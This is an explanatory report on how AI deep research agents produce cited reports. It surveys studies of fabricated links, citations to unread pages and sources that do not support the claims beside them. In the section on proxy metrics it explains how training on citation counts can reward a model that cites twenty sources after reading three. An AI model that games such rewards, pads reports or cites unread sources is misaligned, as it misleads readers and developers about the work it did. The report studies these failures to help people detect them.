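# Optimizing for the appearance of thoroughness in AI research assistants

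## How AI research assistants write a cited report, and what a reader can see of the work

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web or the scientific literature over many steps, and then writes a long report with citations. It is built on a large language model, a program trained to continue text, which its developers have connected to a search engine and other tools. Google launched one in December 2024 that can cover up to hundreds of websites in a single task, according to its product page, *Gemini Deep Research*. OpenAI followed two months later with a product that it said would do in 5 to 30 minutes what would take a person many hours (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). Anthropic has a similar product, and several open-source systems exist.

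A person who gets a long report back after twenty minutes has not watched the work, and at first can judge it by little except how it looks. A system can get better at making reports look thorough without getting better at research, which is what it means to optimize for the appearance of thoroughness.

### From question to report

*Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides these systems into four components: planning, acquiring information, managing memory, and generating the answer. It contrasts these systems with retrieval-augmented generation, an older method in which a program fetches passages from a fixed collection and the model answers from those. A deep research agent instead decides after each result what to look for next.

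The assistant first writes a plan that breaks the question into smaller ones. ChatGPT and Gemini show the user this plan and accept changes to it. Some systems search before they settle on a plan. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026), for example, describes several planning agents that explore outside sources and then refine a joint plan. Other systems write the plan before searching, so they can base it only on the question and any information about the subject already in the model.

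The agent then searches the web. A search typically returns titles, addresses and a few lines from each page, and the agent has to open a page to read more. OpenAI's developer guide to web search lists running a search, opening a page and looking for a phrase inside a page as separate actions in the log. The agent can therefore add an address to its working material after reading only a few lines of the page in the search results.

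The assistant then takes notes, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and a research task soon exceeds that limit. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quoted the company's engineers on their solution. In their system, a lead agent starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each has its own context window, explores one aspect of the question, and condenses its findings for the lead agent. The lead agent also saves its plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

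Finally, an orchestrator, the main agent in such a team, merges the notes into a report. In some systems each note includes its source from the start, and the orchestrator has to keep the two together. Anthropic uses a separate citation agent which, according to the software company ZenML, goes through the collected documents and the report to find a source for the claims. Because that agent matches documents to sentences that are already written, it can mistake a page on the right topic for one that supports the claim. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) proposes a stricter order, in which the system extracts facts from the sources, maps them onto an outline, and drafts each section from facts that still have their sources attached.

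The full log of an agent's searches, page openings, notes and drafts is called its trajectory. According to OpenAI's guide to its deep research models, developers who use them receive part of this log with the answer: a list of every web search call, piece of code the model ran and call to a connected service.

### One claim on its way to a footnote

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare the process to a game of telephone. In the systems they examined, a searcher compresses web pages into summaries and excerpts, a researcher turns those into notes with citations, and the orchestrator writes the final text. They traced individual sentences back through these steps, including one from Nvidia's open-source system AI-Q about a new US Space Force office that coordinates work in cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon.

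AI-Q sends its queries to a commercial search service, which returns the top three pages and a short answer generated from them. In this case the answer included a commitment by the office to ensure that tracking data went to NASA and other partners and into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages contained this commitment. The researcher added it to its notes with two web addresses that the search service had supplied. The orchestrator wrote more cautiously of plans to integrate tracking data into shared databases, and cited three articles.

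A reader who clicks on those citations will find real articles about the right subject, but would have to read them in full to discover that the data-sharing plan is not in them. The researcher and the orchestrator had both kept to the material they received.

That claim went wrong in the searcher's summary, but errors can start earlier, because search ranking determines which sources reach the agent. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of its agent chose content farms optimized for search engines over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs, and the engineers had to add advice on source quality to the agent's instructions. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) note that many retrieval systems choose passages by scoring how similar their topic is to the question's, so a paper that refutes a treatment can score as high as one that supports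 it. They conclude that scale and better training cannot fix such errors. This seems too strong, since the model then reads the passages and can tell support from refutation. Still, a page's appearance in the search results is not evidence that it supports the claim.

Long pages also get cut. The open-source system MS-Agent passes its summarizer at most 50,000 characters of a page, about 8,000 words, so a caveat near the end of a long PDF may not reach it. Even a word-for-word excerpt can mislead without the sentence that qualified it.

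When the researcher merges several pages into one note, it can attribute figures to the wrong source. In one AI-Q note, the researcher wrote that a $1 billion investment in AI by the accounting firm PwC was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The percentage came from other documents, one of them a LinkedIn post, but the note cited only PwC's press release, which does not contain it. A researcher can also make things up. One described a procedure for scheduling the size of a computer cluster on Google's cloud service, with commands that do not appear in the official documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague remark about scheduled limits and kept the citation. The error is harder to catch in the vague version because there is no longer a command to try.

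The orchestrator can also lose a sentence's source, and each round of editing is another chance for this to happen. In one case, it received a sentence about Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders with a link and dropped the link. In AI-Q, it can also cite a page based on the title alone, because it has access to a list of titles and addresses. In MS-Agent, the agents refer to one another's notes by internal codes, and some of these codes remain in the finished report, where they don't lead the reader to a source.

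Some systems add a reviewing agent at the end. Rasheed and colleagues object that the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, and so checks whether the report agrees with the notes. A reviewer working this way would approve the Space Force sentence.

Hirsch and colleagues sort the errors into four types. A sentence may go beyond what the agent received, which they call hallucination. It may be based on a note that had no source. Its source may have been lost, or it may have only some of the citations it needs. How often each type occurs varies widely between agents.

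### What shows on the page and what does not

Readers can see some of the process. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a finished report opens with a table of contents, a section of sources used and a history of the agent's activity. While Gemini works, a panel shows its findings so far and its planned next steps. Few human authors show this much of their work. But a history of steps does not show which source passage supports a given sentence. Source lists also need careful reading. OpenAI gives developers a list of all the web addresses a search retrieved, which is often longer than the list of citations. Its developer guide describes these as pages the model "consulted" but treats opening a page as a separate action, so a listing apparently does not prove that the model opened the page.

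A reader can see other features of a report without effort. The table lists these features, the conclusions a reader may draw from them, and the work needed to check whether those conclusions are true.

| What a reader sees at once | What it suggests | What it takes to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Great length, many headings | The agent covered the question | Reading every passage and asking whether it bears on the question |
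| Many references of different kinds | The agent read widely | Going through the trajectory to see which pages it opened and how much text came back |
| A link that works | The source supports the sentence | Reading the source |
| An exact figure | Somebody measured or calculated it | Tracing the figure to its origin, or redoing the calculation |
| A firm conclusion | The agent looked for evidence against it and found little | Checking the log for such searches, or running them |

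Thoroughness here refers to facts hidden from the reader: the agent opened its sources, the sources support the claims, and the agent looked for contrary evidence. The appearance of thoroughness consists of the visible features listed in the left-hand column.

In careful human work, the signs of thoroughness in the left-hand column mostly accompany actual thoroughness, because faking them is itself a lot of work. Someone who cites sixty papers had to find sixty papers, and has usually at least skimmed them. An exact percentage had to come from somewhere. Thirty pages take days to write, and few people spend days on text that adds nothing. The link was never perfect, since students pad essays and scholars copy references from one another's bibliographies, but it was good enough for a reader in a hurry to use a long and varied reference list as rough evidence of effort.

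A language model can write a reference as easily as any other sentence, because references are short and very regular in format, and it has trained on huge numbers of bibliographies. It can add a sixtieth reference in a moment, but to open and read a sixtieth paper it has to make a tool call and use many thousands of tokens of its limited context window. Checking references has not become easier in the same way, and Rasheed and colleagues argue that a careful reader's main effort now goes into tracing, which means working out which passage supports which sentence.

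OpenAI reported at launch that its model did better on expert-level tasks the more it browsed, so a long report can have real work behind it. But a report without that work can look the same.

A report can look more thorough than the research behind it in several ways. The clearest case is a fabricated citation, which names a source that does not exist. (A stale link, which leads to a page that no longer exists, can look identical to a reader who clicks on it.) An unread citation names a real source whose relevant text never reached the model during the task. An unsupported citation names a real source that does not back the claim beside it. A citation can be both unread and unsupported, but an agent may also misreport a page it has read, or cite an unread page that happens to support the claim. Padding is text that adds length without adding information relevant to the question. Invented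 signs of rigour, such as a precise score that nobody calculated or a description of a check that the agent never made, often accompany it.

### How a look can become a target

Developers, much like readers, cannot trace every sentence to its source when they have thousands of reports to check. To judge whether a new version of an agent does better research, they use a proxy, which is something they can measure in place of what they want to know. For example, they can use the number of citations as a proxy for the quality of the evidence.

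One common proxy is a choice, made by a person or an AI judge, between two answers to the same question. Developers use records of these choices, called preference data, to rank and train models. An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers, and it is far cheaper than an expert. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes how Anthropic used one to score its research agent's reports for factual accuracy, source quality and tool use. A judge may also work from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as naming the main competing theories or including a comparison table.

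These scores can also be used to train systems, as well as to compare finished ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. OpenAI trained its deep research model this way, on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. When the reward comes from a proxy, training strengthens whatever raises the proxy. Reward hacking is when a system raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

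Suppose a rubric gives ten points for a correct answer and five for citing at least twenty sources, and the judge applying it never opens a link. In one attempt, the model reads twenty papers and cites them all. In another, it reads only three but still cites twenty. If both answers are correct, both attempts get fifteen points, and training doesn't favour the first. If the model runs out of time while reading in the first attempt and cites only twelve papers, training favours the second, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

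Shi and colleagues describe a training method called RioRAG that addresses part of this problem. It lowers the reward for wordiness that adds no information, so that the model cannot hack its reward by writing more. But the judge in the example would still be unable to distinguish the twenty papers from the three.

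## Citations to sources that do not exist

By one estimate, the reports of one leading deep research agent in 2025 contained about fifteen links each to pages that had probably never existed. Such an agent should have little reason to fabricate citations, because it has a search engine and could copy every reference from its results.

### Writing a reference from patterns

References follow a regular format, which makes them easy for a language model to invent. A model trained on thousands of dermatology papers can fill in the surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers convincingly, but nothing in its training to continue text checks that these details belong together. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the training objective as favouring fluency and plausibility over accuracy. Later training on human feedback can make this worse, because it penalizes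 "I don't know" and rewards a confident, well-formed answer.

A model's most plausible reference for a famous paper is usually correct, because the paper is cited many times in its training data. The model may have learned little about an obscure paper beyond the field's journals and authors, so it has to guess the rest. Fabrication should therefore be more common on little-studied subjects. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collect earlier tests that support this. In one, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on mental health and fabricated 28 to 29% of its references on binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, but only 6% on major depression.

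Walters and Wilder, in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. The fabricated articles were attributed to real journals. They also included a web link more often than the genuine ones (18% against 5%), so a reader might have thought they were easier to check.

Models seem to have some information about which references are real. Agrawal and colleagues found that models gave inconsistent author lists for references they had invented, but correct author lists for real ones. The models didn't use that information when they wrote the references.

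*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten models. The models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for them, so all the fabrication followed a request to cite. The audit concludes that the request induces fabrication, which is true only in a weak sense, since a model that gives no references cannot invent one. The finding still matters for deep research agents, because their task always includes citing sources.

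Web addresses have patterns too. The address of a government report often consists of the agency's domain, a folder called "publications", a year and the words of the title joined by hyphens. A model can assemble such an address for a report it has never seen. Many addresses also contain an arbitrary part, such as a document number, which the model can only copy because no pattern predicts it. A single wrong digit produces a dead link.

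Search helps because it puts real addresses into the model's context window, which the model is then most likely to copy. Some systems rule out invented addresses by design. WebGPT, an early browsing model from OpenAI, collected its references from pages it had visited. In other systems the model writes addresses as ordinary text, so it can make one up from learned patterns. This can happen when a claim comes from training and still requires a footnote, or when the address has dropped out of the notes, as happened to the link for Warren Buffett's letter in the traces by Hirsch and colleagues. Rao and colleagues also suspect that agents combine pieces of several retrieved addresses into one that doesn't exist, though they could not inspect the commercial systems to confirm it.

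### How many links lead nowhere

Rao and colleagues checked the links in existing answers to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The benchmark's scoring checks whether cited pages support the claims but assumes that the pages exist. The researchers requested every linked page and counted a link as dead if the server did not respond or returned an error other than "forbidden", which publishers often send to automated visitors. They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past versions of web pages. If the archive held a copy from any date, they classified the link as stale. Otherwise, they classified it as hallucinated, which this report calls fabricated.

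They describe this dataset as 53,090 links from ten systems, but the counts for those systems add up to only 23,269. The larger figure apparently includes systems they left out of the analysis.

| System | Links | Dead | Fabricated | Stale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI, deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
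| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

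These are the systems of 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

Each system fabricated between 3 and 13% of its links, and between 5 and 18% of its links were dead. Together, the two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that used a simpler search. Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so it dominates their average. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, less than the simpler systems' average, so these results don't show that deep research agents in general fabricate more.

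The difference looks larger when counted per report. Gemini's agent gave about 113 links per question, and about 15 of them were fabricated. OpenAI's agent gave about 41, with one or two fabricated. Gemini's agent also had one of the top scores for report quality on the benchmark.

These counts leave out fabricated references without a link, but tests in medicine have found similar results. *Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 viewpoint article by Wong, Ong and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Keplinger and colleagues had five agents write a dermatology review. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent were identifiable, and about 70% were completely correct. For the Gemini and Perplexity agents, 47 to 50% of references had fake authors or titles. That category is broader than fabrication because it includes real papers cited with a wrong author. Wong and colleagues also ran one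 test of their own, on biomarkers for cancer immunotherapy. OpenAI's agent produced a table of evidence in under eight minutes, and all its references were real.

For a second dataset, Rao and colleagues gave 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields to three models with search: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 168,021 links, 8.2% were dead, with rates from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. This dataset is the larger of the two, but it provides little evidence about fabrication because the links came from the parts of the programming interface that list search results, so the models did not write most of them. Rao and colleagues give no fabricated share for these links, so the range of 3 to 13% comes entirely from DeepResearch Bench. The second dataset does show that search engines return dead pages. By this measure, if a model had copied every address exactly,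 between 4 and 9% of its links would still have been dead, depending on the provider.

### Stale links and the limits of the archive test

Rao and colleagues use the split between stale and fabricated links as evidence of how each system works. A slightly outdated search index sometimes returns a page that has since disappeared, so stale links suggest that the system did retrieve something. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale. The four smaller OpenAI systems at the bottom of the table had no stale links, and Rao and colleagues infer that these models wrote addresses without basing them on search results.

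The first inference is weaker than it looks, because a model can also remember an address from its training data, and that address may have since stopped working. The zeros are also puzzling, because the four systems had about 110 dead links between them, and a model writing addresses from memory should occasionally produce one that used to work. Perhaps the format of these links, such as extra tracking text at the end, prevented a match with the archived copy.

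Rao and colleagues excluded three further systems that had 100% of their citations classed as fabricated, because the pattern suggested that the systems had done no real web retrieval. But traces by Hirsch and colleagues clearly show one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, retrieving pages, so a measurement fault seems more likely.

Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates conservative lower bounds, which is hard to accept. The Wayback Machine does not hold the whole web, so if a real page disappears before it is archived, the test counts the link as fabricated and the rate goes up. Rao and colleagues concede this in a footnote but argue that other errors lower the rate by more. One is that the test does not count "forbidden" replies as dead links, though some could be. But when they opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so this exception hides almost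 no dead links. The same check showed that 99.1% of pages replying "too many requests" were live, yet the test on DeepResearch Bench counted that reply as a dead link.

Some errors do lower the rate. Many sites redirect wrong addresses to their home page, so an invented link to such a site passes as live. The figures are best read as estimates that could be off in either direction. The second dataset offered a way to find out by how much, because the models had not written those links and almost any that the archive test labelled fabricated would have been a false alarm.

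Pages missing from the archive probably don't fully explain the gap between Gemini's agent (13.3%) and the same model with plain search (4.8%). Still, an agent that cites a hundred pages will reach more obscure ones, which the archive is most likely to lack.

### Letting the model check its own links

Dead links are easy to detect. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line tool that requests a page and, if the server returns "not found", looks for an archived copy. It labels each link as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. They gave it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 435 of the expert questions and let the models check and revise their citations over several rounds. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

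GPT-5.1's result is worse than 0.6%, which matches only the share of links that the tool labelled dead, meaning that an archived copy existed. The tool labelled another 1.8% likely hallucinated, and those links don't work either, so about 2.4% still led nowhere. The tool could not classify 10 to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors.

The models also cited fewer pages. Links per question fell from 46.4 to 11.1 for GPT-5.1, from 28.3 to 18.4 for Claude and from 10.7 to 9.7 for Gemini. Deleting every dead link would have left GPT-5.1 with about 39, so it must have dropped many working links too, unless the before and after figures count different things. They may well, because the earlier figures apparently include every page the search returned. Deletion alone could explain Gemini's whole improvement, because it started with fewer than one dead link per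 question and ended with one link fewer. The experiment therefore shows that models with a link checker give readers few dead links, but not how often they found a better source for the claim. Dropping a bad link still helps the reader, provided that the claim does not stay in the text without support.

A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but ignored the results, proposing the same rejected links again, in some cases through 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were still not live.

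If a checker tests only whether cited pages exist, a model can satisfy it by replacing a made-up citation with any real page. A reviewer of *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, which compares six medical AI research systems, objected that the study had confirmed that replacement references were listed in a scholarly database, but not that they were relevant to the claims.

### Answers from memory, from one search and from a full agent

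In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) measured the effect of search on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. They asked it for the magnetic order of 18 materials, or how the magnetic moments inside each material line up. In the first condition, the model answered from memory. In the second, it received the abstracts from a single literature search. In the third, the MagTrace agent, it could search four literature databases repeatedly and read full papers.

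Citation integrity is a score from 0 to 1 that combines whether the cited papers exist, whether they are acceptable (a retracted paper is not) and whether their abstracts support the claim. It was 0.425 when the model cited from memory, 0.812 with one search and 0.867 with the full agent. The difference between the last two scores is within the statistical uncertainty.

The change is sharper when only the existence of the cited papers is counted. When the model answered from memory, 25% of the magnetic orders that Sun and Peng could check had citations only to titles that matched no indexed paper. This fell to 2% with one search and to zero with the full agent. After one search, the remaining loss in score came mostly from real papers whose abstracts did not support the claim.

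These rates are far below those of the 2025 systems, possibly for several reasons. The model is newer. It searched scholarly databases, whose records have stable identifiers, while the other systems searched the open web. In the single-search condition, the full abstracts also stayed in the model's context instead of passing through a chain of summaries. MagTrace's code also compares the cited papers with those the agent retrieved, and sends the answer back to the model once if it cites a paper that was not retrieved. Rao and colleagues guess that OpenAI's agent may have a similar restriction. The comparison covers only 18 materials from one branch of physics, so it cannot separate these causes.

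*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a comparison of medical assistants, also found that some fabricated no references. All 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant, were verifiable, while DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39 and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro also fabricated none of its 40, but 34 of them were general mentions of guidelines that identified no particular document, so a low fabrication rate can also come from references too vague to check.

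### Invented references in published papers

Some of these references end up in the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers. They searched for each title in two large scholarly databases, then searched Google Scholar for the titles they had not found. Some references have always failed such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models became widespread as a baseline and counted only the excess.

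The excess was close to zero until late 2022. By August 2025 it had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mostly social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references in these four collections for 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued through December. The method cannot show that any particular reference is fabricated. Very recent works may be missing from the databases, which would inflate the excess, although the Google Scholar search should limit this. The method also misses references that combine a real title with invented details, which lowers the excess.

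The fabricated references are spread thinly over many papers and mixed in with real ones, as one would expect if authors ask a model for references and paste in the results without checking each one. In a survey that Rao and colleagues cite, 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, but 42% copied reference entries without checking.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep rise from mid-2024 may reflect the arrival of AI search and research agents. Deep research agents cannot have started the rise, because Google's and OpenAI's came out after it began. They may have contributed later, but a reference list does not show which tool produced it.

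Moderators and reviewers catch few of these references. An estimated 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions got past its moderators, whose job is not to audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there in the published versions. Once other papers repeat an invented reference, Google Scholar can list it as a separate entry, and an agent that searches for the title to check whether the paper exists may find that entry.

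A headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (November 2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The MagTrace results make this plausible for systems that search scholarly databases. Zhao and colleagues' measurements end in August 2025, when the numbers were still rising.

### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the accounting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how companies use AI to serve customers. In June 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, examined the report's 45 references. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, five accurately cited real sources. Another 28 were garbled citations of real sources, usually with a reworded title and often with the wrong author. The remaining 12 were too vague to trace.

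Few of these citations are fabricated by a strict definition, since most of them probably refer to real pages. But the errors fit a model that writes references from patterns. It paraphrased titles that a person would have copied, and it mistook the subject of an article for its author, listing the bank BNP Paribas as the author of an article about the bank. None of the references included a web address, which would have made the pages easy to find.

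Some of the case studies were also wrong. The report claimed that a Japanese railway used AI agents to predict disruptions, but the source it cited seems to be a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that the *Financial Times* verified the errors and that the organizations named in the report disputed the claims about them. KPMG has since taken the report down, according to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI by Using AI*.

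Nobody has shown that a deep research agent produced the KPMG report. GPTZero suspects an AI research or referencing tool because the errors are so consistent, but it doesn't name a product, and the entry in the AI Incident Database lists only generic systems. GPTZero also found ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report in their own answers. KPMG did publish the report, so checking that the cited source exists would not have flagged these citations.

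## Citations to real sources that were not read or do not support the claim

Most links in the reports of recent agents lead to real pages. That tells a reader little about the research, because the existence of the source is only the lowest of six levels that a citation can reach:

1. The source exists.
2. The agent's search returned it.
3. The agent opened it.
4. The relevant passage entered the model's context window.
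5. The passage supports the claim.
6. The agent drew the claim from the passage.

An invented example shows how a citation can reach each level and fail at the next. A report on public transport contains the sentence "Free buses cut car trips in Marlow Bay by 14%", with a footnote to the town council's evaluation of the scheme. The council published an evaluation, but the model may have remembered its title from training without any search returning it. If a search did return it, the agent may have cited it after seeing only the title and two lines of preview. If the agent opened the document, the download may have stopped before the page with the traffic counts. If the counts reached the model, they may show a fall of 14% in the school holidays but only 4% over the year. Even if they show 14% over the year, the model may have already written the sentence from its memory of a newspaper article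 and then looked for a document to attach. The footnote records where the claim came from only if the agent took the figure from the traffic counts.

A citation to a source the assistant did not read fails at the second, third or fourth level, and a citation to a source that does not support the claim fails at the fifth. A reader with only the report and the source can check whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. Checking the second, third and fourth levels requires the trajectory, and the fourth is hard to establish even with it.

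### Citing a page without opening it

Agents open only some of the pages their searches return, which is sensible because many results are useless. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026) measured how often an agent passes over the page it needs, using 540 questions that each asked for one particular scientific paper. With keyword searches, the right paper appeared in the results for 476 questions, but the agent tried to look inside it for only 191. Even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent never looked inside it in 47% of cases. When Li and Zhao made the agent inspect a paper after each search, it made 27% more inspections but reached the right paper on only eight more questions and gave the same number of correct answers.

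An agent can cite a page it never opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the links in reports with the pages the models had opened. Depending on the set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 9 to 19% of the pages it cited, and GPT-5.6 Sol opened 16 to 30%. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1.1 to 3.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 opened 0.2 to 2.3%.

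Some search services return long stretches of page text with each result. The very low Claude figures may reflect a search tool of this kind, so they don't show that Opus 5.5 cited nearly everything without reading it. In the experiments in *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), each result came with up to 10,000 characters of the page, so the agent could read a short article in full without opening it.

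A reference list can also grow after the search has ended. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined reports from Asta, a research assistant for scientific literature. For half of the queries, the report cited more papers than the main search had retrieved as relevant. The system apparently keeps adding and discarding papers while it writes. The count alone doesn't show how much of each added paper the model saw.

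Even a log entry showing that an assistant opened a page does not prove that it received the content. Servers return the status code 200 when a request succeeds, and many programs take this code as proof that they have the content. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, tested that assumption on 7,293 pages with a simple program that downloads pages without running their scripts. By automatic labels, 20.9% of the pages that arrived with code 200 lacked the main content. The program had instead received an empty frame, a bot check, a refusal or an unrelated page. A closer review of a sample suggests that the true share is somewhat lower, but still about a fifth.

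Three scientific publishers, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer, were among the four sites that accounted for two thirds of the refusals and robot tests in a set of pages that earlier AI answers had cited. A full browser retrieves much of the missing text but took about 12 times as long per page, which gives developers a reason to avoid it. Commercial agents may well do better than Zhang's simple program. But a link checker that relies on the status code, such as the one Rao and colleagues released, will count an empty frame as a live page.

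### Working links, relevant pages, unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested how often the cited page backs the sentence. Their 130 research questions came from two existing benchmarks, and they compared 14 models, each working as a deep research agent with web search. A program paired every sentence with its links and downloaded the pages, and each pair then went through three tests:

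- **Link:** the page opens and has accessible content.
- **Relevance:** an AI judge decides whether the page is on the same topic as the claim.
- **Support:** an AI judge checks the facts, numbers, dates and assertions in the sentence against the page. The citation fails if the page contradicts them, lacks them or leaves the matter uncertain.

The researchers calibrated the support judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

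| Model | Queries with a cited report | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
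| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

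For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks a few footnotes and skims the pages will find almost nothing wrong. The three open-source models mostly failed to produce a cited report. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Opus 4.5 on support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

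Each model probably answered fewer than 130 questions. Every figure in the column for cited reports is a multiple of one thirtieth, which 130 questions could not produce, so the number of questions per model was apparently 30 or a multiple of 30.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how much two of the models could search by capping tool calls. More than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant at every setting, but the pages' support for the claims fell.

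| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, supported claims | Claude Opus 4.6, supported claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They attribute the decline to information overload. An agent that retrieves more pages has more facts to keep apart, and attaches more of them to the wrong page. This is plausible, and it happened when Nvidia's AI-Q merged several pages about PwC into one note. But other features of the experiment could produce a similar decline.

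The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, about 800 words. The paper doesn't mention this limit for the support judge, though in its outline of the procedure both judges receive the same page text. If the limit applied to both, a long document would easily be judged relevant, because its opening usually shows its topic, but any figure cited from page ten would be judged unsupported. Deeper searches would then score worse simply because they turn up more details from long documents.

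The rule for pairing sentences with links could also affect the score. When a link stands at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any inferences of the model's own that no page was meant to support. If longer searches lead to longer passages between links, this rule alone would lower the score. The claims also change as searches get longer. After two tool calls, an agent has little to report beyond the main facts on a page or two, and those are easy to get right.

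The samples also look small. The paper gives no sample sizes for the depth experiment, but 78.6% could be 11 of 14 citations, and the Claude figures from 10 to 100 calls could each come from fewer than 50 citations, about as many as one long report contains. The size of the drop also differed greatly between the two models, at 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that more searching makes citations more reliable, but it is weak evidence about why they get worse.

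Onweller and colleagues also argue that models that cite more are less accurate. Their evidence is largely that OpenAI's models cited the most and Anthropic's had the best support. Models from different companies also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of citing more.

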